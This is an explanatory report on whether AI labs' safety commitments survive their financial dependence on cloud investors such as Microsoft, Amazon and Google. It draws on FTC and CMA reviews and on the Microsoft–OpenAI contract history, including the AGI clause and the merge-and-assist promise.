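# Do AI labs' safety commitments survive dependence on large investors?

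## What is a safety commitment, and why do labs depend on large investors?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are the best-known frontier labs that no larger company owns. Google DeepMind is a frontier lab owned by Google. All three have made safety commitments, which are promises to test a model, to limit it, or to delay or withhold it if it looks too dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic have also taken tens of billions of dollars from a few technology companies. Some of these companies are cloud investors, which own a stake in a lab, rent computing power to it and, in most cases, sell AI models of their own.

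### What a lab makes, and what it costs

Engineers train a model by running a huge body of text and other data through a neural network while software adjusts the network's internal numbers, called model weights, until the network predicts the data well. The weights are stored as files, and copying them costs almost nothing compared with training the model. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, or train it further to remove the refusals its maker put in. The Biden administration's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) calls weights "the most essential part of an AI system".

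AI labs train their models on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, and need still more to serve those models to customers. In 2025 Anthropic had nearly $4.6 billion in revenue and spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure, roughly triple what it spent on them in 2024, according to Almazora's (2026) report on the draft prospectus for its stock market listing, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*. Its operating loss exceeded $8 billion. It needed outside money to cover that loss, and the companies that own the data centres had both the cash and the chips.

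The investors also had a way to get much of their money back. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer protection agency, used confidential documents to study the Microsoft–OpenAI, Amazon–Anthropic and Google–Anthropic deals. Their report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), found that the agreements committed the labs to spend a large part of each investment on the investor's own cloud. The staff called this circular spending and thought it might be one way for the investors to reduce their potential losses.

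Amazon and Google have invested much more in Anthropic since that study. As of January 2025, public reports put Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at $13.75 billion, Amazon's in Anthropic at $8 billion and Google's in Anthropic at $2.55 billion. By 19 November 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading, Amazon had put in about $18 billion and Google about $33 billion, including $10 billion of shares it bought at the listing. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%. Amazon's stake would rise to 23.6% if it converted all its notes into shares. *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that, as of June, Anthropic had a further $15 billion available under an Amazon financing facility.

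OpenAI's largest backers have changed as well. In February 2026 it announced $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank, saying in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) that it needed "compute, distribution, and capital". The round reached $122 billion in March, with Microsoft also taking part. By 2 October the three big investors had paid in full, and SoftBank had invested a total of about $64.6 billion for roughly 13% of the company, according to IT之家's *曝OpenAI融资再落袋200亿美元，英伟达、软银和亚马逊已出资约90%* (2026), which partly relays reporting by The Information. A further round followed in November. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) described its first $11 billion, and the total had reached $15 billion by 12 November, according to a CNBC figure cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15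 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026).

The percentages are a poor guide to influence at Anthropic, because Amazon's and Google's shares carry no vote and the seven founders keep control through a single special share. The computing contracts probably matter more. Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion by July 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036, whether or not it uses the machines. These payments total more than four times what the two companies have invested, and average about $27 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. OpenAI had more than $665 billion of chip and data centre commitments by July, according to a figure from The Information that Deutscher cites.

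Bills like these make safety promises harder to keep even if no investor asks for anything. A lab that holds back a finished model or stops a training run still owes the money. It can use some of the idle chips to serve existing customers, but it gives up whatever the new model would have earned. Larger fixed payments make a promised delay more expensive.

This dependence has limits. Anthropic's listing was due to raise $81.3 billion from the stock market, and the company is moving towards dedicated data centres and chips that it leases directly. The investors also need the labs. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue. But Anthropic now relies more on the cloud companies to sell its models. According to Lichtenberg, about 44% of its income came through their marketplaces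 between January and September 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that it could not fully anticipate the conflicts of interest this creates.

### Five kinds of promise

People use "commitment" for anything from a promise in a press release to a legal duty. The important differences are who can enforce the commitment and who can change it.

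| Kind | Who makes it | Who can enforce it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | A company, usually at a government's invitation | Nobody directly, though a regulator may act if the company deceives customers | The company |
| Safety framework | A company, for itself | Its own managers and board | The company |
| Charter or corporate purpose | Founders, directors and shareholders | Directors, and in some cases shareholders in court | The board together with voting shareholders |
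| Contract | The parties who sign | Any of those parties, in court | The same parties, by agreement |
| Statute | A legislature | Regulators, prosecutors and courts | The legislature |

Seven companies made the best-known voluntary pledges at the White House in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Inflection, a startup that later licensed its models to Microsoft and lost most of its staff to it. They promised internal and external security testing before release, protection for unreleased model weights, and public reports on what their systems can and cannot do. The fuller text published by the White House said only that the companies intended to keep the promises until regulation covered much the same issues. The agreement did not provide for an auditor, and AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that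 some of the promises called for outside oversight without detailing who would provide it or hold the companies to account.

Sixteen organisations, including all seven of the White House group, made a stricter promise at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the UK government had added more names by February 2025. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits each signatory to setting thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and to not developing or deploying the model if it cannot bring the risks below them. But the signatory chooses the thresholds (with input from "trusted actors", such as its home government), judges for itself whether a model has crossed them, and may change its approach if it publicly explains why.

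There is a little early evidence of how companies treat such pledges. At the previous summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). This looks more like slowness than refusal, since only six months had passed, but it does show that the institute could not make them move faster.

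The Seoul signatories also committed to publishing safety frameworks, the policies in which a company sets out the safeguards that particular dangerous capabilities require. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. A framework is usually much more specific than a pledge. It might require stronger security and filtering once a model can give real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. But the company wrote it and can rewrite it. There is a fair case for allowing this, since a threshold set in 2023 may turn out to measure the wrong thing, and the Seoul text cites "the evolving state of the science" as its reason for letting approaches change. However, an outsider often cannot tell whether a company moved a threshold because the tests improved or because a rival was about to release something.

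A company's stated purpose is harder to alter. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) quotes the purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". OpenAI's operating company has the same legal form. The form gives directors cover: they can choose caution over profit without breaching their duty to shareholders. It rarely forces them to. Under the law of Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, shareholders with a large enough holding can sue if directors ignore the balance, while members of the public cannot. (OpenAI also has a document called the Charter, from 2018. That one is a public statement of principles, and legally it is closer to a pledge.)

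Contracts are legally enforceable, but usually only by the parties to them. If a lab makes a safety commitment in an agreement with its investor, only the investor can take the lab to court over it, and the two can drop the commitment whenever they both want to. Some joint arrangements fall between contract and custom. Microsoft (2023), answering questions from the UK government, described the Deployment Safety Board that it and OpenAI set up in 2021. The two companies agree on levels of capability that trigger a review before a model is first released or used in a product. Their teams then write up the risks they found and the tests they ran, and the board considers these reports. Microsoft afterwards separately reviews the product built on the model. GPT-4 went through this process, which Microsoft expected "to evolve over time". Such a board could provide a second check on a hasty lab,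 or it could add another company's commercial motives to the decision. Whether anyone could enforce its decisions in court depends on the contract behind it.

Statutes are the only kind of safety commitment a company cannot decline. A legislature can impose duties on whoever develops or supplies a model, as the European Union's AI Act does.

### Three events that test a promise

One such event is a leadership crisis. Every kind of promise except a statute depends on someone, either inside the company or at the other party to a contract, who has the authority to invoke it and is willing to. If directors and a chief executive fight over who runs the lab, that authority is in doubt. An investor with no vote may still influence the outcome, because it can offer the staff jobs or decide how much computing power to provide. OpenAI had such a crisis in November 2023.

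Safety staff may also leave, and a framework needs people to design the tests, run them, and tell a product team when a launch must wait. The Seoul signatories promised to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to this work, but did not specify a number of people or a budget. If many safety staff leave, a company can lose much of its ability to carry out its published policy without changing the text.

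Transferring models or staff to an investor also poses a difficulty that is partly legal.

Suppose a lab called Alder publishes a framework promising not to release any model that can talk a novice through making a dangerous virus until outside testers have tried and failed to get past the safeguards. Alder's cloud investor, Brant, holds an IP license, a contractual right to use Alder's models without owning Alder. Alder trains a new model, the testers break the safeguards within a day, and Alder holds the model back. But Brant already has the weights on its servers. The model passes Brant's own, easier tests, and Brant builds it into its office software. Neither company has broken a promise, because Alder released nothing and Brant never adopted the framework, but the public can now use a model that the framework was meant to keep from them.

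Or suppose Brant doesn't take the weights, but hires Alder's chief executive and fifty of its sixty researchers, who know how to build the model again. Alder's framework still applies to Alder, which has hardly anyone left to train a model, while the researchers who left now work under Brant's policies. In a full merger, Brant would normally take on Alder's contracts, but the framework was never a contract, so Brant's managers could keep it or drop it.

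Alder could have closed the gap by writing its thresholds into the license, which would have obliged Brant to apply them. A statute covering anyone who deploys such a model would also close it. A shared pledge would help less. Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed the Seoul commitments, as did OpenAI and Anthropic, but each signatory sets its own thresholds, so Alder and Brant could both sign and comply yet reach opposite decisions about the same weights.

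## What rights do cloud investors get in return for their money?

In the Alder example, Brant had one right, a license to use Alder's models. Real cloud investors have several others, but most of the contracts are secret. The best public account of these contracts is still the FTC staff report of January 2025, because the agency could compel the companies to hand them over.

### What the FTC staff could see

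In January 2024 the FTC sent orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act. That section lets the agency demand documents and written answers from companies even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. The orders covered the investment agreements, including side letters, and documents on how much influence each investor had over its partner's decisions, including decisions to launch or discontinue products. They also covered the companies' own analyses of competition, but not safety testing.

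The companies provided information up to September 2024, and the staff added public information up to January 2025. Because the staff had to protect trade secrets, they blacked out a lot of detail and often wrote "at least one partnership" without naming it. Readers can learn, for example, that one partnership gave the cloud company input on some subject, but not which subject.

This competition study made no finding about safety, and the staff considered even the deals' effect on competition to be beyond its scope. The terms show what an investor could do in a dispute over a risky model, but they don't show that any investor has done it.

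### Rights that could affect a release

Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carried no votes, while Microsoft was entitled to a share of OpenAI's profits, reportedly up to $92 billion. Press reports also described revenue sharing in all three partnerships, in some cases including sales through the lab's own API (the paid service that connects other companies' software to a model). Shareholders have some reason to want caution, since a disaster would lower the value of their shares. A revenue share pays out only when customers use the model, so a postponed launch immediately costs the investor money. Neither shares of this kind nor revenue sharing gives the investor any power to object, but both affect what it would want to ask for.

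Some cloud investors get consultation rights, which give them a chance to make requests of the lab. In at least one partnership, the cloud company's executives could advise the lab's management, and in at least one, the investor got advance notice of important decisions. FTC staff found that investors had used these rights to varying degrees. An investor that hears early about a delay can argue against it before the public knows a launch was planned, though it could also warn the lab about a flaw. Microsoft also had a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board for about seven months, until July 2024.

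Parity clauses can restrict how a lab launches its models. At least one partnership effectively required the lab to keep the models on its partner's cloud level with those on its own API. The lab could not release a new model itself before launching it on the partner's cloud, or reserve substantially better models for its direct customers. In an internal document, one cloud company listed the kinds of parity it had sought. Its "core ask" was to get models and updates at the same time as the lab's own customers, and it also wanted equal features, pricing and marketing.

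A lab can comply with this kind of clause by withholding a model from everybody, but the clause can interfere with partial releases. Suppose a lab wants to offer a new model to a few hundred customers on its own service first, watch how they misuse it, and widen access a month later. Under the clause as the staff described it, the model would also have to be on the partner's cloud from the first day, unless the contract makes an exception for trials. The clause could also delay a launch if the partner isn't ready. Equal access to updates improves safety when an update repairs a dangerous fault. Which of these effects matters most depends on the clause's wording, which is still secret.

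The staff also found that multiple partnerships gave the cloud company access to models, training methods or source code, in some cases with rights to test or sell them. One cloud company saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model could compete. At least one had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them. In at least one partnership, the companies exchanged employees, who might spend most of their time inside the other firm. One respondent called such employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. An embedded engineer can teach the investor how to test a model for dangerous abilities or how to build a more capable one, and the lab's safety framework doesn't bind the investor in either case.

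At least one investor also received weekly revenue trends from its partner. An investor with those figures could estimate the cost of a delay almost as it happened.

The labs commit to spending money on their investors' cloud services, so some of the investment returns to the investors. In January 2025, the publicly reported minimums were $4 billion from Anthropic to Amazon and $3 billion from Anthropic to Google. OpenAI's commitment to Microsoft was publicly known only to be in the billions. At least one cloud company had said publicly that its investment and its cloud contract were separate and negotiated by different teams. The internal documents suggested that the two were linked at more than one company. One document listed a large cloud commitment as the first reason for the partnership.

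Another cloud company reasoned that it was taking little risk, because if its partner ran out of money it could rent the machines to someone else or use them itself. This is financially sensible, but it also gives the company more bargaining power than the lab. A lab that falls out with its supplier may have nowhere to train its next model, while the supplier can offer its scarce chips to other developers, who, at least in late 2023, had waited months for them.

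### Why a supplier doesn't need a vote

The harder it would be for the lab to leave its cloud investor, the more unequal their positions are. FTC staff divided the obstacles to leaving into contractual and technical switching costs.

Minimum payments and exclusivity terms raise the cost of leaving a cloud company. A lab that has promised to spend billions with one company pays twice if it moves the work elsewhere before the commitment runs out. It may also need to stay to get that company's next investment. Moving very large amounts of data out of a cloud can also incur fees.

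Chips and software make it technically difficult for a lab to switch clouds. Amazon and Google each design AI chips that they rent out only through their own clouds. The software that controls Amazon's Trainium chips doesn't work on other makers' chips, so a lab that stops using them has to rewrite part of its code as well as find new machines. Switching may also be slow. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, Azure, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still migrating 17 months later. A move today could take longer because labs' systems are far larger, or less time because their engineers and AI models are much better at rewriting code.

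These costs can give a supplier leverage even if it has no formal right over the lab's decisions. Suppose a contract guarantees a lab's chips for this year but leaves next year's expansion to be negotiated. The supplier can agree quickly or slowly, provide good machines or older ones, and allow or refuse purchases from a rival. If the lab is holding back a model, its managers know they will be negotiating with the supplier in six months, and they may release the model without being asked.

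FTC Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, joined by Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, voted to publish the staff report but dissented from its fifth section, which includes the discussion of switching costs (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). He called the section speculation from a quick study of only three partnerships, and advised readers to skip it or read it with "tremendous skepticism". His objection is strong against the staff's predictions about the market's future, which they had hedged heavily. It is weaker against their discussion of lock-in, because the minimum payments and chip-specific software already existed.

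Holyoak (2025) pointed out in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* that some of these companies had made commitments to the Biden administration about how they would develop AI. She also wanted to know whether contracts between them might include design requirements that restricted free speech. A safety advocate might want more design requirements in the contracts, since a license term is one way to make an investor apply a lab's limits. Holyoak and the advocate would disagree about which limits are legitimate, but both think a private contract can determine what the public gets.

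### How the UK tested for influence

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers, examined how much influence, if any, each investor in the same three partnerships has over the lab it funds.

UK merger law recognises three levels of control. The highest is a controlling interest, or outright legal control. The second is de facto control, the practical ability to determine a company's policy, meaning its strategic direction and how it sets and pursues its commercial objectives. The lowest is material influence, the ability to significantly affect policy without dictating it. Votes and board seats count as evidence, and so do supply contracts if the lab depends on the supplier enough for the supplier to sway its policy. The CMA can review a deal only if the investor gains one of these levels of control or moves to a higher one, and only if the business is big enough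 in the UK.

The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) found the deal too small to review, because Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million and the two companies did not together supply 25% of any UK market. The CMA therefore did not decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. Amazon could consult and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, and could formally raise concerns with them. The CMA redacted another right in the full decision but disclosed it in a separate summary with the same title. Anthropic had to tell Amazon first about any potential change of control, so that Amazon could make a counteroffer. If Anthropic got into trouble, Amazon would have an early chance to buy it, and the buyer of a lab can rewrite its safety framework.

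Anthropic has grown much bigger since the CMA closed the Amazon case. If even 1% of its $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026 came from the UK, its UK revenue would have passed £70 million in six months. The CMA probably could not close a case about a similar deal on the same ground today.

The CMA decided Google's case on whether it had influence over Anthropic, and concluded in *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) that it did not. Google had non-voting shares, no board seat and no power to withhold consent to Anthropic's plans. It did have consultation rights, but other investors had the same or similar ones, and their interests might differ from Google's. Anthropic also appeared to have avoided depending on one company, with Amazon as its main cloud provider, several routes to customers and a range of funders. The companies' internal documents recorded a lot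 of contact, mostly about technical matters, and the CMA found no evidence that Anthropic was deferring to Google. It added that using several suppliers is "not in itself a bar" to finding that one of them has influence.

The Microsoft decision is the most informative of the three, despite heavy redactions. The CMA invited comments in December 2023, after Microsoft offered jobs to OpenAI's staff during the leadership crisis. It formally opened the case on 4 March 2025 and closed it the next day, according to the timetable in its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023). Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019, but it was too late for the CMA to review that. The only remaining question was whether Microsoft had since gained de facto control.

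In *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the CMA decided that Microsoft had not gained control of OpenAI, though it had "a high level of material influence". It found that Microsoft could use its control of OpenAI's computing supply to put significant pressure on the lab. Microsoft also had influence over whom OpenAI could do business with. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about a planned collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration didn't go ahead. The CMA redacted most of the explanation. The evidence against control included OpenAI's new investors, its deal with Apple, and its sale of products that competed with Microsoft's. In January 2025 Microsoft had also given up part of its exclusive right to supply computing. The CMA gave that change particular weight, so it might have decided differently a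 few months earlier.

Safety came up once, when OpenAI told the CMA that it alone decided how to divide resources between research and training, safety work and commercial products. That statement is relevant, but OpenAI was then denying that Microsoft had any material influence over it. By September 2024, OpenAI was giving the CMA examples of how Microsoft used its leverage, but it was also negotiating a corporate restructuring with Microsoft, which gave it a reason to stress the pressure. The published decision doesn't settle which account was more accurate about safety spending, because the CMA was assessing whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI's commercial policy. That policy includes when to release a model, but only partly covers how much testing the model needs first.

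### The 2026 deals, and whether more suppliers help

Both labs have since spread their business across more cloud companies. *OpenAI and Amazon announce strategic partnership* (OpenAI, 2026) describes terms that closely resemble those the FTC staff studied. Amazon would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI would add $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business, AWS. This brought OpenAI's total commitment to $138 billion, nearly three times Amazon's investment. OpenAI would also use about two gigawatts of Trainium chips. AWS became the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for running teams of AI agents, and the two companies agreed to develop customised models for Amazon's own products.

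Amazon paid OpenAI only $15 billion of its $50 billion investment at the start. Amazon (2026) disclosed in a securities filing that the two companies had signed a cloud contract and a collaboration agreement in connection with the investment. GeekWire examined the filings and reported that the remaining $35 billion would lapse if the collaboration agreement ended. Until Amazon paid the rest, OpenAI could not leave the commercial partnership without losing that money.

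According to GeekWire, two events could oblige Amazon to pay: OpenAI filing for a stock market listing, and a milestone that the companies kept secret. Tom's Hardware relayed a report by The Information that the money might depend on OpenAI reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can. Mentat's *The $35 billion on five days' notice* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, denied this. The choice of milestone matters for safety because a payment tied to a capability or a product launch would reward OpenAI for getting there sooner, while one tied to, say, a regulator's approval would not.

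Amazon has now paid in full without a listing (Drecksler, 2026, *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment*). Amazon could also buy the remaining shares whenever it liked, so the payment alone doesn't prove that OpenAI hit the secret milestone.

Google and Amazon have invested far more in Anthropic since the FTC report, but the minimum cloud payments Anthropic owes them have grown even faster, from a publicly reported $7 billion to more than $231 billion.

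Having several suppliers makes a lab less dependent on any one of them. OpenAI can now train on machines that Microsoft doesn't own. Microsoft kept a right of first refusal in January 2025 but lost it in a renegotiation that October, according to Rallies' *Amazon Extends AWS-OpenAI Deal by $100B, Invests $50B; Slate Auto Raises $650M*. If one supplier stalls over next year's chips, the lab can turn to another. The CMA rightly treated this as evidence of independence in both the Google and the Microsoft cases.

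But a second supplier helps less if the lab has also promised to pay it large sums. Anthropic can't easily drop Google or Amazon while it still has minimum payments of that size to make, and neither company's special chips can run in the other's data centres. Distribution can remain exclusive even when computing isn't, as with Frontier. Parity clauses might also multiply, and if several clouds each insist on getting a model as soon as anyone else does, a small first release becomes harder to arrange.

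The CMA's reasoning about Google also relied on the investors wanting different things. They often do, since Amazon would like Anthropic to use Trainium and Google would like it to use Google's chips. But their interests are much closer on the timing of a release, because each earns money when customers run the new model on its cloud. A lab can use competition between two suppliers to negotiate a better price, but it will find it harder to use that competition to delay a release when both want the model this quarter.

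Amazon and Microsoft have now each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. An investor in both labs loses less when one delays a launch, because some of that lab's customers will go to the other, so it may have less reason to press for the launch. The lab that delays still loses those customers, and its own investor may be selling them the other lab's products.

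## What did Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI allow, and how did they change?

Microsoft's deal with OpenAI is the best documented of these partnerships, largely because of a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left in 2018, accused the lab of abandoning its nonprofit mission and also named Microsoft as a defendant. The case made public many internal emails, memos and depositions, and in 2026 the original 2019 contract. Musk's side selected many of these exhibits to support his claims, so the record is incomplete. The companies published short summaries of the two latest versions of the deal, from October 2025 and April 2026.

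### The 2019 license and the meaning of AGI

In 2019 OpenAI was a nonprofit that had just set up a for-profit subsidiary with a cap on investors' returns. Microsoft invested $1 billion, with an option to invest a second billion, according to GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 of the court documents. In exchange, Microsoft got a commercial license to OpenAI's technology and the exclusive right to supply its cloud computing.

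OpenAI presented this license as a limited one that excluded AGI. In its July 2019 announcement, it said that building a product would change its focus, so it would instead "license some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them.

The two companies therefore needed a definition of AGI. Their 36-page contract defined it as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), which relays a report by The Verge. They took this almost word for word from OpenAI's 2018 Charter, whose definition Willison quotes in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026).

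This definition is based on how much useful work a system can do, not on how dangerous it is. A model that could guide a novice through making a virus would not be AGI if it was bad at accounting, law and most other work. The definition also leaves open questions such as which jobs count and how far the system has to outperform people at them.

OpenAI's board had the power to decide whether the company had reached AGI. The Information reported during a later renegotiation that Microsoft had access to OpenAI's technology through 2030, and that the only risk to that access was that the board might decide the AI could outsmart humans. Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the provision in 2019 because they thought it would never take effect. People in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy at the time.

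Accounts differ on what Microsoft would have lost if AGI had been declared. GeekWire says a declaration would have cut Microsoft off from future models, while Willison says it would have voided Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. The phrase "pre-AGI technologies" fits GeekWire's account better, since it suggests that Microsoft would have kept the older models.

### How 85% of the money became a veto

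Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board and, as its corporate development executive Michael Wetter testified, "zero voting rights". But it did have a right to approve certain decisions. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 describes "Major Decisions" that needed investors' consent, including changes to the company's structure, payments to the partners, and any merger or dissolution.

OpenAI's for-profit arm was a partnership, and its investors were limited partners, who put in money but don't manage the business. A Major Decision needed the approval of limited partners who had contributed a majority of the money. Microsoft's $1 billion was 85% of the total, which implies that the others had put in less than $200 million combined. Microsoft could therefore block a merger even if every other limited partner wanted it.

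Microsoft could use the veto to block decisions, but not to order OpenAI to merge, dissolve or do anything else. The decisions GeekWire lists are about ownership and money, and do not include releasing or withholding a model. A reader in 2019 might reasonably have thought the veto had little to do with safety.

Microsoft's approval right became very important in 2025, when OpenAI wanted to convert its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. Wetter testified that the right covered the conversion. A financing round led by SoftBank depended on completing the conversion by the end of the year, so OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to get the money.

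On 11 September 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding that gave them 45 days to agree on final terms. Microsoft's bankers at Morgan Stanley valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, while OpenAI's bankers at Goldman Sachs valued it at $353 billion. The memorandum set Microsoft's stake at 32.5%, which the SoftBank round then diluted to about 27%. At the final valuation of $500 billion, that stake was worth about $135 billion.

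The agreement they closed on 28 October covered shares, but it also extended Microsoft's license and removed the OpenAI board's power to cut Microsoft off by declaring AGI. Microsoft made concessions too, and the court documents don't make clear which concessions were exchanged for which. But OpenAI needed Microsoft's signature to restructure, so Microsoft could renegotiate a clause it had accepted when AGI seemed far away. A veto over corporate structure can therefore affect safety terms that it doesn't directly cover.

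The companies did not mention in either of their later announcements whether Microsoft still has this approval right.

### The promise to help a rival

The veto over mergers also conflicted with one of OpenAI's most unusual safety commitments, which became known as the merge-and-assist clause. In its Charter, OpenAI promised that if another project with good values and a serious approach to safety came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. This was meant to avoid a race in the final stages, when developers might not have time for safety precautions. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but said the promise might apply, for example, if the other project had a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years.

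Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI and now Anthropic's chief executive, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands during the Microsoft negotiations, according to a 2026 New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Preserving the merge-and-assist clause was at the top of the list, and Altman agreed to it. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered an added provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled.

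Amodei confronted Altman, who denied that the provision existed. Amodei then read it aloud to him and eventually got another colleague to confirm to Altman that it was there. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

The OpenAI memo from the same month lists mergers among the Major Decisions, which supports Amodei's account of the text. It doesn't establish what Altman knew or said.

How much the provision harmed the promise is more debatable. Microsoft could refuse a merger, but the reported veto did not force OpenAI to keep competing. OpenAI could still have stopped training its own models or lent its researchers to the other project, so in that sense "eighty per cent" seems too high. But a merger is the surest way to end a race between two labs, because it leaves one management and one set of shareholders. Without a merger, OpenAI would have found it much harder to persuade its investors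 and staff to help a competitor for nothing in return.

Microsoft also had a particular reason to refuse. In June 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, argued for the investment partly because he had become "very, very worried" about how far ahead Google was in training models. Google owned DeepMind, one of the labs most likely to get close to AGI before OpenAI. So the promise might well have required OpenAI to work with the company that Microsoft was paying it to catch. Microsoft could have consented anyway, but it had never made the promise itself.

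In June 2025 Altman wrote on his blog that "the takeoff has started", referring to superintelligence. Farrow and Marantz point out that, under the Charter's promise, this was arguably the moment when OpenAI might stop competing and start cooperating. OpenAI has kept competing. It can argue that no other lab was clearly ahead or clearly shared its values, and under the Charter, OpenAI judges both.

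### A second test, based on profit

Microsoft invested up to $2 billion more in March 2021, $10 billion in January 2023 and $750 million in late 2024. Each investment came with a new Joint Development and Collaboration Agreement covering computing and the commercial use of OpenAI's technology, according to Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, an unofficial dossier that cites the court's filings. The companies could therefore revise the license each time OpenAI needed money. Before the 2021 round, Altman told Microsoft's team that OpenAI was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet".

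In December 2024 The Information reported on an undisclosed agreement from 2023. According to documents OpenAI gave investors, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to, about $100 billion. Press reports have called this "sufficient AGI".

After 2023, then, there were two reported tests:

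- The board could declare that OpenAI had built AGI in the Charter's sense, which depends on what work a system can do.
- OpenAI could show that its systems were able to generate the $100 billion, whatever else they could or couldn't do.

The available accounts don't make clear how the two tests fitted together. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit figure as an addition to the older definition, so a system would have to meet both. GeekWire's account of the terms in force until October 2025 mentions only the board's declaration. The Decoder also reports that a source told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. If that source was right, neither test could have kept a new model from Microsoft before 2030.

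The profit test makes sense as protection for investors, who would not lose their license until OpenAI could pay them everything they were owed. Microsoft was entitled to up to $92 billion, including $60 billion that, by Ithildin's figures, began growing by 20% a year in January 2025. If the profit required by the AGI test rose with investors' entitlements, the test would have become harder to pass each year. When the test became public, OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

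The $100 billion threshold is close to useless as a safety test. A lab could have a model capable of causing a catastrophe years before the lab could earn that much. It could also earn the money from many fairly ordinary products.

### October 2025: a panel, and a license that outlasts AGI

*The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025) lists the new terms. If OpenAI declares AGI, a panel of independent experts must now verify it. Verification would end Microsoft's exclusive rights, its rights to OpenAI's research methods, and OpenAI's revenue share payments. It would no longer end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products, which run through 2032 and "now include models post-AGI, with appropriate safety guardrails" (Microsoft, 2025).

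There was a reasonable case for the panel, because OpenAI would save a lot of money by declaring AGI early and Microsoft would benefit from denying it for as long as possible. But the companies did not announce who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use, as The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless then make it the linchpin* pointed out. Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also made clear in a joint podcast that they had no shared definition of AGI or timeline for it, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*. The contract defined AGI, but the two men evidently did not treat that definition as settling the matter.

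The guardrail phrase is the only explicit safety condition on Microsoft's license in the announcement, and it applies only to models built after AGI. The companies did not explain what guardrails would be appropriate, who would decide, or what would happen if they disagreed.

Microsoft's rights to "research IP", meaning the confidential methods used to develop models, last until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first. Research IP includes "models intended for internal deployment or research only". Beyond this, the companies say, "research IP does not include model architecture, model weights, inference code, finetuning code" and data centre technology, and "Microsoft retains these non-Research IP rights". Excluding weights from research IP helps Microsoft, because its rights to research IP expire sooner.

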